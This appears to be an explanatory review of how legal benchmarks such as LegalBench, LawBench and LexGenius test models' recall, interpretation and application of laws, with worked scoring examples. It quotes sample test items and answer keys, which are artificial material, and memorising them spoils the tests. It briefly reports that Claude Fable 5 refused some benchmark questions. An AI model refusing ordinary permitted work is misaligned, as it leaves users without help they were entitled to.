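# Testing whether language models understand laws, regulations and treaties: recall, interpretation and application of rules

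## What it means to test whether a model understands a legal text

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text a user gives it. People now ask these programs what a statute requires, whom it covers and whether some act would break it. Researchers measure the quality of the answers with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that can be given to many models. Each benchmark has an answer key, which contains the correct answers or lists of points that an answer must include. Benchmarks on legal texts use three kinds of questions. A recall question asks for a fact that the text states, such as a date, a definition or the body responsible. An interpretation question asks what a provision means, whom it covers or what it is for. An application question gives some facts and asks what the rule requires or what legal result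 follows.

Research in this field judges a model's "understanding" by its performance. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy* (Nay and Daily, 2022) considers only observable behaviour and sets aside whether a model understands language the way a human does. It reserves the word "understanding" for applying what the model has learned to a new task, which is a fairly demanding standard. In its example, a model trained only on law from before the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, is given the GDPR and a company's privacy policy and correctly determines whether the policy complies. This tests whether the model can apply rules when the text is supplied. The test would be hard to run today, since a current model has very probably read the GDPR and a good deal of commentary on it.

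### The parts of a rule

An invented rule is enough to show what these questions work on:

> Section 7. (1) Anyone who keeps a beehive must register it with the county within 30 days of setting it up. (2) Subsection (1) does not apply to a hive that a school keeps for teaching. (3) In this section, "school" means a school that holds a licence under section 3.

Subsection (1) has a condition (someone keeps a beehive) and a consequence (a duty with a deadline). Subsection (2) is an exception, subsection (3) is a definition, and the mentions of subsection (1) and section 3 are cross-references. Real statutes have a similar structure. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, sets out the template that lawyers usually start from when they draft bills for the US House of Representatives. The general rule comes first, then exceptions and special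 rules, with definitions further down. A reader who stops after the first sentence gets the main message but doesn't learn who is exempt.

Small words can change what a law means. According to the same guide, "means" limits a definition to the items listed, while "includes" leaves it open to others. "Shall" makes an action compulsory and "may" makes it optional, but "may not" prohibits it. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* notes that a defined term keeps its statutory meaning even where everyday usage differs. An unlicensed tutoring college is therefore not a "school" under section 7, even if it calls itself one.

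Changing a cross-reference can change a provision's effect even when its subject appears the same. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark built from Thai court decisions, gives an example from Thailand's Bankruptcy Act. Section 116 once protected good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections". An amendment replaced those words with "Section 115", so buyers lost their protection against section 114.

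Legal texts also differ in binding force. A statute binds because a legislature has enacted it. In the United States, a bill normally has to pass both houses of Congress and go to the President, though Congress also passes resolutions that only express a view. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers from a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes guidance as statements in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion, without the force of law that legislative rules carry. An agency announcement, such as a press release about a new deadline, usually just reports law made elsewhere. Treaties bind the states that have agreed to them, but whether a private person can rely on one in a national court varies from country to country. So a benchmark whose answer key comes from an agency's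 web page tests knowledge of the agency's account of the law, which usually but not always matches the law itself.

### Three questions from one rule

Section 7 yields a question of each kind:

- Recall: within how many days must a keeper register a new hive? (30.)
- Interpretation: does the exception cover every hive that a school keeps? (No, only hives for teaching.)
- Application: a licensed school sets up two hives on 1 May. Pupils study one in biology lessons, and the caretaker runs the other to sell honey. By 15 June the school has registered neither. Has it broken section 7? (Yes, for the honey hive, whose deadline was 31 May. The teaching hive is exempt.)

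This sorting comes partly from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme used in education. Benjamin Bloom, who worked on examinations at the University of Chicago, started it so that universities could share test questions aimed at the same learning goal, and his group published it in 1956. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) summarises the later version, which has six levels. The first three matter here: *remember* (retrieving knowledge from long-term memory), *understand* (working out the meaning of a message) and *apply* (using a procedure in a given situation). The higher levels are *analyze*, *evaluate* and *create*. LawBench and PolicyBench both sort legal questions by similar levels.

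Bloom's group assumed that a student must master each level, starting with recall, before the next. The revisers relaxed this assumption and let the levels overlap in difficulty. Explaining something, which belongs to *understand*, can be more complex than executing a routine procedure, which belongs to *apply*. The order holds even less well for language models, because a model can apply a rule given in its prompt that it could not have recalled.

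The other scheme is IRAC, which American law students learn and which stands for issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks, illustrates it with a company that sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and owns a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its "principal place of business", which helps decide whether a federal court can hear a case against it. The rule, from a Supreme Court decision, is that this is the place from which the senior officers direct the company. Applying the rule means recognizing that the chief executive and the board are such officers and that they work in California. The conclusion is that the company's principal place of business is in California.

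The two schemes match only partly. Recall questions correspond to *remember* and to the rule step, and application questions correspond to *apply* and to the last two steps of IRAC. Interpretation fits under *understand*, but Guha and colleagues treat it as a separate skill that arguably does not fit within IRAC. Spotting the issue has no obvious place among Bloom's first three levels. Interpretation and application are also hard to separate. Whether "teaching" in section 7 covers an open day for parents is a question of interpretation. It becomes a question of application if it names a school and a date, though the hard part is the same. Guha and colleagues classify two tasks on applying the US tax code as interpretation.

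### Closed book, open book, and two ways to fail

A researcher can ask any of these questions in a closed-book or an open-book test. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without being given the legal text. In an open-book test, the model has access to the text, or to a search over it, when it answers. A common open-book method is retrieval, in which software finds passages that look relevant and places them in the prompt.

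For recall questions the difference is stark, since an open-book recall question is little more than a reading exercise. For application questions it is more interesting. Suppose a model recalls the governing rule with probability *r*, and correctly applies a rule that it has in front of it with probability *a*. To get a closed-book scenario right it has to do both. If the two are independent, and lucky guesses are left out, then

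closed-book score ≈ *r* × *a*

while the score on the same scenarios with the right provision in the prompt is about *a*. Now take one model with *r* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.9, and another with *r* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.6. Both score 54% closed-book. The first needs a copy of the statute. The second mostly knows the statute already and goes wrong afterwards. Nothing in the 54% tells them apart. With the rule supplied, the first model climbs to 90% and the second stays at 60%, and dividing 54% by the open-book score gives back *r*. A low closed-book score on scenarios therefore does not show which step failed; it takes both versions of the same questions.

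Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran this comparison on 500 Thai cases, with answers graded from 0 to 10. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with public weights, scored about 3.8 from memory and 6.38 with the sections that the court had relied on in its prompt. A good part of its closed-book trouble was not knowing Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, scored 7.40 from memory, and even with the court's sections supplied no model got past 8.04. For the strongest models, then, missing statutory text costs little, and most of the remaining shortfall lies in the reasoning from statute to case. (The grades are points on a marking scale and not shares of right answers, so one cannot divide them to get *r*, but the comparison works the same way.)

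They also tested models with a search tool, which adds a third way to fail. In a related experiment on 13 open-weight models, the search found the court's sections only 48% of the time, even when it searched the law in force on the date of the decision. An open-book score with search depends on both finding the rule and applying it, so only a test that supplies the right provision isolates *a*.

The assumption that recall and application are independent may not hold. Within one model, well-known rules are probably easier both to recall and to apply, in which case the true closed-book score will be somewhat above *r* × *a*. Models that recall rules better also seem to apply them better. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 German exam-style cases and, separately, recite statutory provisions from memory. The two scores had a correlation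 of 0.92. Giving seven of the models the statutes cited in the reference solutions raised their opinion scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100, so missing text explains little of the gap between models. More likely, training that helps a model retain more statutory text also makes it better at legal argument, though Zubaer and colleagues draw no causal conclusion.

The gain may also be small because applying a statute takes more than its text. Zubaer and colleagues cite earlier work on German employment contracts in which full-text legal sources helped models moderately and condensed examination guidelines helped more. A model's *a* therefore depends on what the tester puts in the prompt.

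The other factor, *r*, also includes noticing that a provision is relevant, which a model has to do before it can recall it, because a scenario rarely names the rule that governs it. In the German cases, the fact patterns cite about four provisions on average, and the reference solutions about 52. Recall can also depend on how a question is asked. *Measuring AI Reasoning (2026)*, a guide for researchers, points to cases in which a model answers correctly in one direction and fails when the question is reversed. A model might know what section 7 requires when asked about "section 7", but not think of it when reading about a school with two hives. A model's score on recall questions can therefore overstate its *r* on scenarios.

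A model that fails to recall a law may still give an answer that looks sound. *GRACE (2026)*, a study of models on Canadian law, includes a small model trained to answer with the text of an Act in the prompt. With the Act supplied, 19.5% of the model's citations lacked support. Without it, 83.2% did, but the model still wrote fluent answers containing quotations.

### Turning answers into scores

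The formula above ignores guessing, which multiple-choice tests cannot. Suppose a model that does not know the answer picks an option at random and is right with probability *g*, the chance level: 25% with four options, 50% for true or false. If it knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

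Correcting for guessing turns a raw score of 62% on four-option questions into (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 49%. The same score on true-or-false questions becomes (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 24%. A corrected score of zero means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative score means it did worse. Benchmarks in other fields use the same correction, including *MuseBench (2026)*, on the audiovisual arts, and *FactoryBench (2026)*, on industrial machines. Without it, scores on true-or-false recall questions and four-option application questions are a poor basis for comparing recall with application.

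Correcting for chance only removes the effect of blind guessing. The wrong options in a multiple-choice question may still be so weak that a model can eliminate them without knowing the rule. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law (2026)* reports a model that answered 92.7% of 300 three-option questions correctly with no legal text (closed-book) and 94.3% with the relevant article supplied, a difference well within noise. The closed-book score is still 89% after correcting for chance. The paper attributes it to elimination, helped by Polish legal material in the model's training data. On another Polish test with three options, other models scored between the mid-60s and the high 70s closed-book and improved substantially with retrieval, so the format alone doesn't explain the first model's high score.

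Free-text answers avoid distractors, but someone has to mark them. Counting the words that an answer shares with the key is easy but unreliable. In *Beyond Case Law (2026)*, some models scored well on word overlap while a grader checking legal content gave them under 20%. That grader was itself a language model, as is now common, and such a judge compares the answer with the key and awards a mark. Model judges can be biased towards long answers or answers in their own style, so Zubaer and colleagues used three and took the median mark. They also tested the judges on essays with known marks: the reference solutions scored 100, and solutions to the wrong case scored 0. Human marking is not fully reliable either. In one study they cite, the harshest and most generous marks for the same law-exam answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18.

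How a benchmark combines the points in an answer can matter as much as who marks them. A correct answer to the hive question makes three points: the teaching hive is exempt, the honey hive is not, and the deadline has passed. Strict scoring passes an answer only if every required point is right, while partial-credit scoring counts each point separately. A model that gets each point right 80% of the time, independently, averages 80% with partial credit and 51% under strict scoring. Application answers tend to need more points than recall answers, so strict scoring can by itself make application look like the weaker skill. Marking only the final "yes" can overstate a model's skill, since the model may reach it for a bad reason or for none. Guha and colleagues therefore mark explanations twice, once for errors and once for whether they contain any inference from the facts.

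Answer keys also become outdated. Akarajaradwong and colleagues rechecked their earlier benchmark two years after its release and found that 2.3% of the citations in its main set no longer matched the current statute.

The last threat to a score is contamination, which means that the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. The law itself doesn't count as contamination, because a closed-book test is meant to measure whether the model has learned the statute. But a model that has memorised the answers may get a scenario right without any legal reasoning, in either version of the test. Zubaer and colleagues keep their cases private. They also searched the models' essays for long word-for-word overlaps with the reference solutions and found no evidence that any model had memorised one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues split their questions into a secret test set and a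 public set drawn in the same way. A model that scores much higher on the public set than on the secret one has probably trained on the public questions. For the 13 models they compared, the two scores differed by at most 0.16 points out of 10.

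## LegalBench: recalling a rule and applying one that is supplied

LegalBench scores rule recall and rule application separately. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 59.2% on the recall tasks and 89.9% on tasks that ask for the legal result of a set of facts. GPT-4 had to know the rule for the recall tasks, while the prompt supplied it for the others. The two groups of tasks also cover different law. For both reasons, the scores don't show that language models apply law better than they remember it.

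### Where the tasks came from

Guha and colleagues published a call for tasks in August 2022 and spread it through mailing lists and conferences on legal computing. Legal academics, practising lawyers and computational researchers contributed tasks that they considered useful in practice or interesting as tests of legal reasoning. The organisers checked the submissions for legal correctness, and the contributors became co-authors, which is why the paper has 40 authors.

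The 162 tasks draw on 36 collections of data. The team adapted some of these from published datasets. CUAD, for example, is a set of long contracts with annotated clauses, designed to test whether a program could find those clauses. LegalBench turns it into 38 yes-or-no tasks on single clauses, such as whether a clause lets one party audit the other. Other tasks use previously unreleased data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research, and the contributors wrote the rest for LegalBench. Most models of the time could read only a few pages at once, so the benchmark has no long documents. It also leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers might disagree.

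Each task is a set of similar questions, at least 50 of them and 563 on average. The team sorted the tasks into six types of reasoning:

| Type of reasoning | Tasks | GPT-4's average score in 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | 5 | 59.2 |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | 89.9 |
| Rule-application | the same 12 | 82.2 for correctness, 79.7 for analysis |
| Interpretation | 118 | 75.2 |
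| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | 79.4 |

Rule-conclusion and rule-application share their tasks. For rule-conclusion the model gives only the legal result, and for rule-application it also has to explain it. (Another passage of the paper has slightly different counts, but these are the ones that add up to 162.)

Only three of the tasks use statutory text. These are presumably the two on the US tax code, from the SARA dataset, and one on whether a statute lets private people sue. Of the 118 interpretation tasks, 86 come from three collections of contracts, so the interpretation score mainly measures how well a model reads contracts. The score also combines very different results. GPT-4 averaged at least 88% on the short CUAD clauses and at least 90% on the statutory clauses about private lawsuits, but only 47.8% on multiple-choice questions about merger agreements.

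### Class actions, a bicycle and telemarketing

In one question from the recall task Rule QA, the model has to name the four requirements for class certification under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Class certification is the step at which a US federal court lets a few people sue on behalf of a large group. The answer key is "numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy". This means that the group must be large, its members must have legal or factual questions in common, the representatives' claims must be typical of the group's, and the representatives must be able to protect everyone's interests. The prompt contains no other information about class actions, so a model that didn't learn the list in training has to guess.

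A rule-conclusion question about a bicycle requires much less knowledge. The prompt first explains that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a body of commercial law that US states have enacted, governs sales of goods. It defines goods as movable things, such as cars, apples and books, and adds that the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. Alice then agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the model has to choose whether the UCC or the common law governs the contract. To reach the correct answer, the UCC, the model only has to notice that a bike is a movable thing.

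Only one of the 12 tasks applies an agency's regulation to conduct, which makes it the closest to regulatory compliance. It uses the US Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule. Each question describes what a company told its customers, and the model decides whether the company broke either of two provisions on deceptive practices. 16 CFR 310.3(a)(1) requires certain disclosures, such as important restrictions on an offer, and 310.3(a)(2) forbids misrepresentations, such as lying about those restrictions.

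Six of the other 11 test a single rule, "diversity jurisdiction", which lets a federal court hear a dispute if the plaintiffs and defendants come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The easiest version has one plaintiff, one defendant and one claim. The hardest has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant. Half of the rule-conclusion average therefore depends on how well a model can compare states and add up claims.

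### Grading explanations by hand

Software can check whether a model answered "UCC", but a person with legal training graded the explanations from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-1, using a guide to the inferences each question requires. The grader read 30 answers per model for each of the diversity tasks and all the answers for the other six tasks.

An explanation is graded as correct if it doesn't misstate the rule or the facts, reach the wrong result, or contain errors in logic or arithmetic. It is graded as containing analysis if it draws the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. For Alice's bike, an explanation that only restates the contract and the rule and concludes that the UCC applies is correct but contains no analysis. To pass on both, it must also state that a bike is a good.

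This standard can be demanding. In one question, the issue is whether Henry negligently hit Kelly with his car, and Kelly reports that a witness saw him on his phone. GPT-4 correctly called the report hearsay and went through the elements of the rule, but the grader failed it on analysis because it had not explained how being on the phone bears on negligence.

All three models did worse once they had to explain themselves:

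| Model (2023) | Right result (%) | Correct explanation (%) | Explanation with analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

The columns are not fully comparable, since asking for an explanation changes the prompt and the grader read only a sample of the diversity answers. But a drop of almost 20 points for GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 suggests that they often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one diversity question, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly found no jurisdiction, because the sum is too small. It also wrote that the parties fail the test because they are "both from different states", which is what the test requires.

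On the diversity tasks, models also sometimes got the arithmetic or the comparison with the threshold wrong, for instance by treating $50,000 as more than $75,000. In answering a question about a bike shop in Louisiana, Claude-1 made up the fact that the owner was domiciled there and used it as a ground for letting a Louisiana court hear the case. On the telemarketing task, models described a failure to disclose but cited the provision on misrepresentation. The company had broken the rule, but a compliance officer who relied on such an answer would be looking at the wrong duty.

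### Why GPT-4's scores do not show that application is easier

In the notation of the previous section, the recall tasks measure something like *r*, the chance that a model knows a rule, and the rule-conclusion tasks measure something like *a*, the chance that it correctly applies a rule it has been given. Because the two groups of tasks use different rules, GPT-4's scores of 59.2% on recall and 89.9% on application do not establish that missing knowledge was its main weakness. The recall tasks cover the citizenship laws of many countries, the ethics guidance for New York judges and the citations of court decisions, along with the general rules in Rule QA. The application tasks use standard American law school topics such as hearsay and diversity jurisdiction, whose rules GPT-4 may well have memorized.

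Guha and colleagues ran one experiment that kept the questions the same and varied the prompt. On a selection of the rule-conclusion tasks, they gave GPT-3.5 either a prompt that only named the rule ("diversity jurisdiction") or one that also explained it. The explanation helped considerably on the bicycle task, a trademark task and two of the diversity tasks. On the rest it made little difference or even hurt. They suggest that GPT-3.5 had already learned some of the rules in training, or that some questions were too hard for it even when the prompt explained the rule. Either would account for a lack of improvement, and the experiment cannot show which one applies. Because both prompts named the rule, the experiment also didn't test whether the model could identify which rule was relevant.

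Guessing does not explain the gap. Three of the five recall tasks are yes-or-no questions and the other two require free text, so guessing would score roughly 30% on average. Ten of the 12 rule-conclusion tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 43%. (The smallest models of 2023 scored near these levels. BLOOM-3B, for example, got 20.6% on recall and 45.0% on rule conclusion.) After a rough correction for guessing, GPT-4 scores about 42% on recall and 82% on rule conclusion, which widens the gap.

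A more serious problem is that five tasks are too few to support general claims about recall. GPT-4 beat Claude-1 on the recall average by only 1.5 points, yet Claude-1 did better on Rule QA, citizenship and judicial ethics. GPT-4's lead must therefore come from the two tasks on case citations, where the model has to name the case behind a quotation or check a citation that the prompt proposes. That skill is useful, but it is different from knowing what a rule requires. The rule-recall label is also rather broad. *Task organization*, a page from Hazy Research, the Stanford group that hosts the benchmark, applies it to any question about what the law in a jurisdiction does or does not permit, and some of those questions need interpretation as well as memory.

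The high average for rule-conclusion also hides some failures to apply a rule. The hearsay task groups its questions by the condition that decides the answer. Hearsay is a statement made out of court that someone introduces to prove that what it says is true. GPT-4 scored 97% on ordinary hearsay and 75% when the statement was a gesture, such as pointing. When the statement was introduced for a purpose other than proving its truth, and so was not hearsay, GPT-4 scored 45% on 20 yes-or-no questions, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 got only 25% of these right, so it called most of them hearsay. Every prompt included the rule. The groups are small, and Guha and colleagues do not offer the results as rigorous statistics, but a model that had memorized the rule could fail in the same way.

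Prompt wording changed scores by similar amounts. On four of five tasks, GPT-3.5 did significantly better, by up to 21 points, with plain-language instructions than with the technical instructions given to legal annotators. On the fifth, it did substantially worse. The choice of worked examples also affected scores. A 30-point difference between two groups of tasks, each with its own prompts, therefore does not necessarily reflect a difference between two skills.

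### LegalBench in 2026

Vals AI, a company that tests language models and publishes the results, still runs new models on LegalBench. On 13 October 2026, its leaderboard covered 151 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a margin of error of 0.33 points, so these scores don't reliably rank the top three. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered whenever Fable 5 refused a question, though this mainly affected other benchmarks.

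The top scores have risen slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 83.6% in the spring 2025 edition of Vals AI's *LegalBench Benchmark*. By October 2026, Vals AI considered the overall score largely saturated and pointed readers to the differences between types of reasoning. The best models reached about 92% on issue-spotting and rule-conclusion, while the top score for rhetorical understanding was 84%. GPT-4 had already scored 89.9% on rule-conclusion in 2023. Vals AI's runs may differ in prompts and averaging, but there was clearly little room left for improvement.

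Recall seems to have improved more, at least for well-known American rules. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI's o1 preview scored 98% on Rule QA, and Vals AI attributed much of that model's lead over others to the rule tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recall is a lasting weakness of language models. Some of the improvement may be due to contamination. The Rule QA questions were online before LegalBench appeared, and the whole benchmark has been public since August 2023, so a recent model could easily have been trained on the questions and their answers.

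Some wrong answers on Rule QA are not failures of memory. Vals AI gives the example of a question, which it calls tricky, about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The answer key lists Rule 4, which covers the first notice a defendant gets of a lawsuit. An earlier Claude Opus model and Meta's Llama 3.1 both gave Rule 5, which covers the papers the parties send each other later. The answer Vals AI shows also mentions Rule 4 as the rule for serving a summons and complaint, so the model evidently recalled both rules but interpreted "notice" more broadly than the question's author did.

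Low scores can also be misleading when a model fails to answer in the required format. Almost all the tasks want a single word or a choice from a list, but Claude 2, an older model, kept writing a paragraph, so Vals AI had to write special software to extract its answers. In the 2023 tests, Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, often produced blanks or random characters. Its score of 34.9% on rule-conclusion, well below chance, is therefore very little evidence of how well it understood law.

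### Longer questions and stricter scoring

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a newer test from the same company, requires the model to find the law itself. The model gets tools for searching the web and case law, and up to three hours for each question. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, the reference answers and the lists of required points. A model judge checks each answer against its list, which has 9.35 points on average.

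The question about Alice's bike has one step, and its prompt supplies the law. One of the public sample questions also involves the UCC but takes several steps. A Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company buys them and leases them to the haulier. The compressors fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt, but the lease makes payments "absolute and unconditional". The model must decide whether the haulier can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers. One of the tested models answered no to both. It had to find Virginia's version of UCC Article 2A, show that this was a "finance lease" and not a consumer lease, see that the duty to pay became irrevocable once the haulier had accepted the trailers, and check that the usual implied warranties do not bind the lessor in such a lease.

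Partial-credit and strict scoring give very different results here. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 earned 90.58% of the available points, but only 55.29% of its answers contained every required point. Most of this gap comes from the length of the lists. A model that got each point right 90.58% of the time, independently, would complete a list of nine or ten points about 40% of the time. The actual share is higher, partly because some lists are much shorter than others and probably also because the misses are concentrated in the harder questions.

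Vals AI ranks models by the strict score because, it argues, a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, since it reads well but omits something critical. This is a fair argument for someone about to rely on the answer, but the strict score is less useful for comparing skills because the lists of required points range from one item to 31.

By 5 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place with 55.77%. Scores are multiples of 1/208, so it led Claude Opus 5 by one question.

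Legal Research Bench has no recall category, but it separates some kinds of interpretation and application. Across all the models, the pass rate was 37.8% on questions about how regulations and agency guidance implement a statute, 26.4% on interpreting statutes, and 25.5% on finding the controlling legal test and applying precedent to facts. The last two rates are too close to rank, especially since one question can have several labels. The pass rate was lowest, at 20.7%, on questions that require a model to reconcile several authorities, such as courts that disagree, and every model did worse on these than on the rest.

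LegalBench scores are a poor guide to how well models do on Legal Research Bench. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is fifth on LegalBench with 87.40%, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 86.97%, but it passes only 20.67% of the questions on Legal Research Bench, compared with 55.29% for Opus 5. Gemini takes about four minutes on a question and Opus 5 takes half an hour. This difference can't fully explain the gap, because Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max matches Opus 5's score in a little over five minutes per question.

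## How LawBench and PolicyBench sort questions by level

LegalBench sorts its tasks by the steps of legal reasoning. LawBench, from 2023, and PolicyBench, from 2026, sort theirs into memorization, understanding and application, based on the first three levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Many of their questions don't test the recall, interpretation or application that the level names suggest. LawBench's understanding tasks include no questions about what a provision means, and half of PolicyBench's application questions are about the reasoning and values behind a policy.

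### LawBench's 20 tasks

*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 models on the law of mainland China, where judges rely more on statutes than on earlier cases. The benchmark has two memorization tasks, ten understanding tasks and eight application tasks, many with 500 questions each. Fei and colleagues expected that a model would need the lower-level skills before it could excel at the higher-level ones. Some tasks call for several abilities, so they classified each task by the main ability it requires.

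In article recitation, one of the two memorization tasks, the model gets the number of an article and has to write out its text. For Article 257 of the Criminal Law, the answer key is the whole provision: anyone who uses violence to interfere with another person's freedom to marry faces up to two years in prison, or two to seven years if the victim dies. Software scores the answer with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the key share in the same order, even with other words in between. GPT-4 scored 15.4 out of 100. Articles of a criminal code share a lot of wording, so a model could probably earn a few points by reciting the wrong one, and GPT-4 evidently reproduced very little. The score doesn't show whether it knew what the articles say, because a correct paraphrase loses most of the points and the only clue is an article number, which a lawyer would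 look up.

Scene-based article prediction gives the model a scenario and asks which article applies. In the published example, a company's board appoints one of its directors as manager too, and the model has to name the provision that allows this, Article 114 of the Company Law. Fei and colleagues count the task as application, but the question already states what the provision permits, so the model mostly has to recall where the rule is. The questions are like this because ChatGPT wrote them from the text of individual provisions. The team kept the pairs with accurate answers, which left questions on 252 core provisions. ROUGE-L suits this task badly because the answer key restates the rule along with the article number. An answer that echoes the scenario and cites the wrong article can therefore outscore one that gives only the right number. GPT-4 scored 27.5, below ChatGPT's 31.3.

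The ten understanding tasks test how well models process legal documents. Models correct errors in sentences from court papers, sort marital disputes into types, pick out suspects and stolen goods, and summarise news reports, including one about a fire at a company in Shanghai. None of the tasks tests whether a model can work out what a provision means or whom it covers, so the understanding scores are not evidence of how well models interpret rules.

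Some application questions also need very little law. In one task, the model calculates the amount of money involved in a crime. In the example, a man stole 26 chickens, and the facts end with the answer, an official appraisal of their total value at 2,094 yuan. Because models often wrote out their working, the software accepted any answer containing the correct number. GPT-4 scored 77.6% on this task.

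GPT-4 averaged 35.3 for memorization, 54.4 for understanding and 54.1 for application. As with LegalBench, recall looks like the weak point, but these averages mix word overlap, accuracy and several other measures. Two tasks allow a fairer comparison because both use four-option questions from JEC-QA, a collection of Chinese bar exam questions. One set tests legal knowledge, such as which law decides whether a marriage is valid when a Chinese court hears a divorce case with a foreign element. In the other set, the model reads a description of a case and has to work out the legal result.

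| Model (2023) | Knowledge questions (%) | Case questions (%) | Both, corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2 | 48.6 | 40 and 31 |
| ChatGPT | 36.0 | 27.4 | 15 and 3 |

When the source and format are the same, application becomes the weaker skill, as one would expect of a closed-book test. ChatGPT scored barely above chance on the cases.

### Prison terms with and without the article

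LawBench also has a pair of tasks that differ only in whether the prompt includes the text of the law. Each uses 500 criminal cases from CAIL2018, a Chinese dataset. The model receives the facts, the charge and the number of the article that applies, and predicts the prison term in months. In the second task, the prompt also includes the text of the article.

In one example, a man named Sun climbed into a fellow villager's courtyard, smashed and burned belongings worth 1,580 yuan, and punched the owner when he came home. Sun later paid compensation, and the victim forgave him. Article 245 allows up to three years in prison, or a shorter form of detention, for illegally entering someone's home. Sun's sentence was four months.

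Supplying the article made surprisingly little difference to the better models, and it helped only a minority overall:

| Model (2023) | Score without the article's text | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| ChatGPT | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| StableBeluga2 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| InternLM-Chat-7B-8K | 63.2 | 67.2 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 59.8 | 72.8 |

Of the 51 models, 34 scored lower with the article than without it, and 17 scored higher. Fei and colleagues conclude that most models cannot properly use the text of a law, and that adding retrieval alone may not improve them.

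However, the task is a poor test of that. Article 245 sets a maximum but doesn't explain why Sun got four months rather than thirty. The sentence depends on how Chinese courts usually sentence such cases and how much weight they give to compensation and forgiveness, so a model could understand the article perfectly and still have to guess the number of months. Also, both prompts name the article and the charge, so a model that had learned the sentencing range in training gained nothing from seeing it again.

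The longer prompt may itself have been a problem for weaker models. Adding the article raised the average input from 616 to 939 characters. The article came at the end of the prompt, and the team cut off the end of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), so some models may have seen only part of the article.

Prison-term scores depend on the logarithm of the gap between the predicted and actual term, scaled from 0 to 100, not on the percentage of exact answers, so a rough guess can earn a good score. XVERSE-13B scored 75.7 on prison terms but 0% on the bar exam's knowledge questions. Most models did not score higher with the article than without it, but their scores are still among the highest in LawBench. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), an overview of the field, incorrectly reports that the vast majority of models fail the version with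 the article.

### LexGenius: a later test of Chinese law

LawBench's scores are now mainly of historical interest, since most of the models it tested had 13 billion parameters or fewer and even GPT-4 is long out of date. *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark of Chinese law, found a larger gap between knowing the law and applying it. Its 8,385 four-option questions come from recent exam papers and court cases. The team avoided existing datasets to reduce the chance that models had already seen the questions. A language model adapted exam questions that had more than one right answer and drafted new questions from the cases. Nine master's students in law reviewed the results. Two scored each question independently on five criteria, including legal accuracy and whether only one option was right, and a third settled large disagreements.

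LexGenius covers all six of Bloom's levels but combines the first two, remembering and understanding, in one category called legal understanding. It therefore cannot separate recall from interpretation. Application has its own category, with questions on analysing cases, choosing and citing the right law, and combining laws from different fields.

DeepSeek-R1, which had the best overall average of the 12 models, scored 67.4% on legal understanding and 45.9% on legal application. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 56% and 28%. Six legal professionals scored 89.1% in both categories, so the application questions don't seem to have been harder for people. The model's lower application score is therefore better evidence of a weakness in application than LawBench's averages are of a weakness in recall. Application was the lowest-scoring of the seven categories for ten of the 12 models.

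Within application, DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.0% on choosing and citing laws, which is partly a matter of recall, 46.8% on analysing cases, and 37.9% on combining laws from different fields. Liu and colleagues also tested four small models with retrieval, but their software searched other LexGenius questions instead of the statutes, so the experiment is not an open-book test of the law. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

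### From documents to questions in PolicyBench

PolicyBench covers two countries and a much wider range of texts. Bao, Zhang and colleagues built it from policy documents of the Chinese government and the US federal government. They presented it in *PolicyLLM*, published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language and computing.

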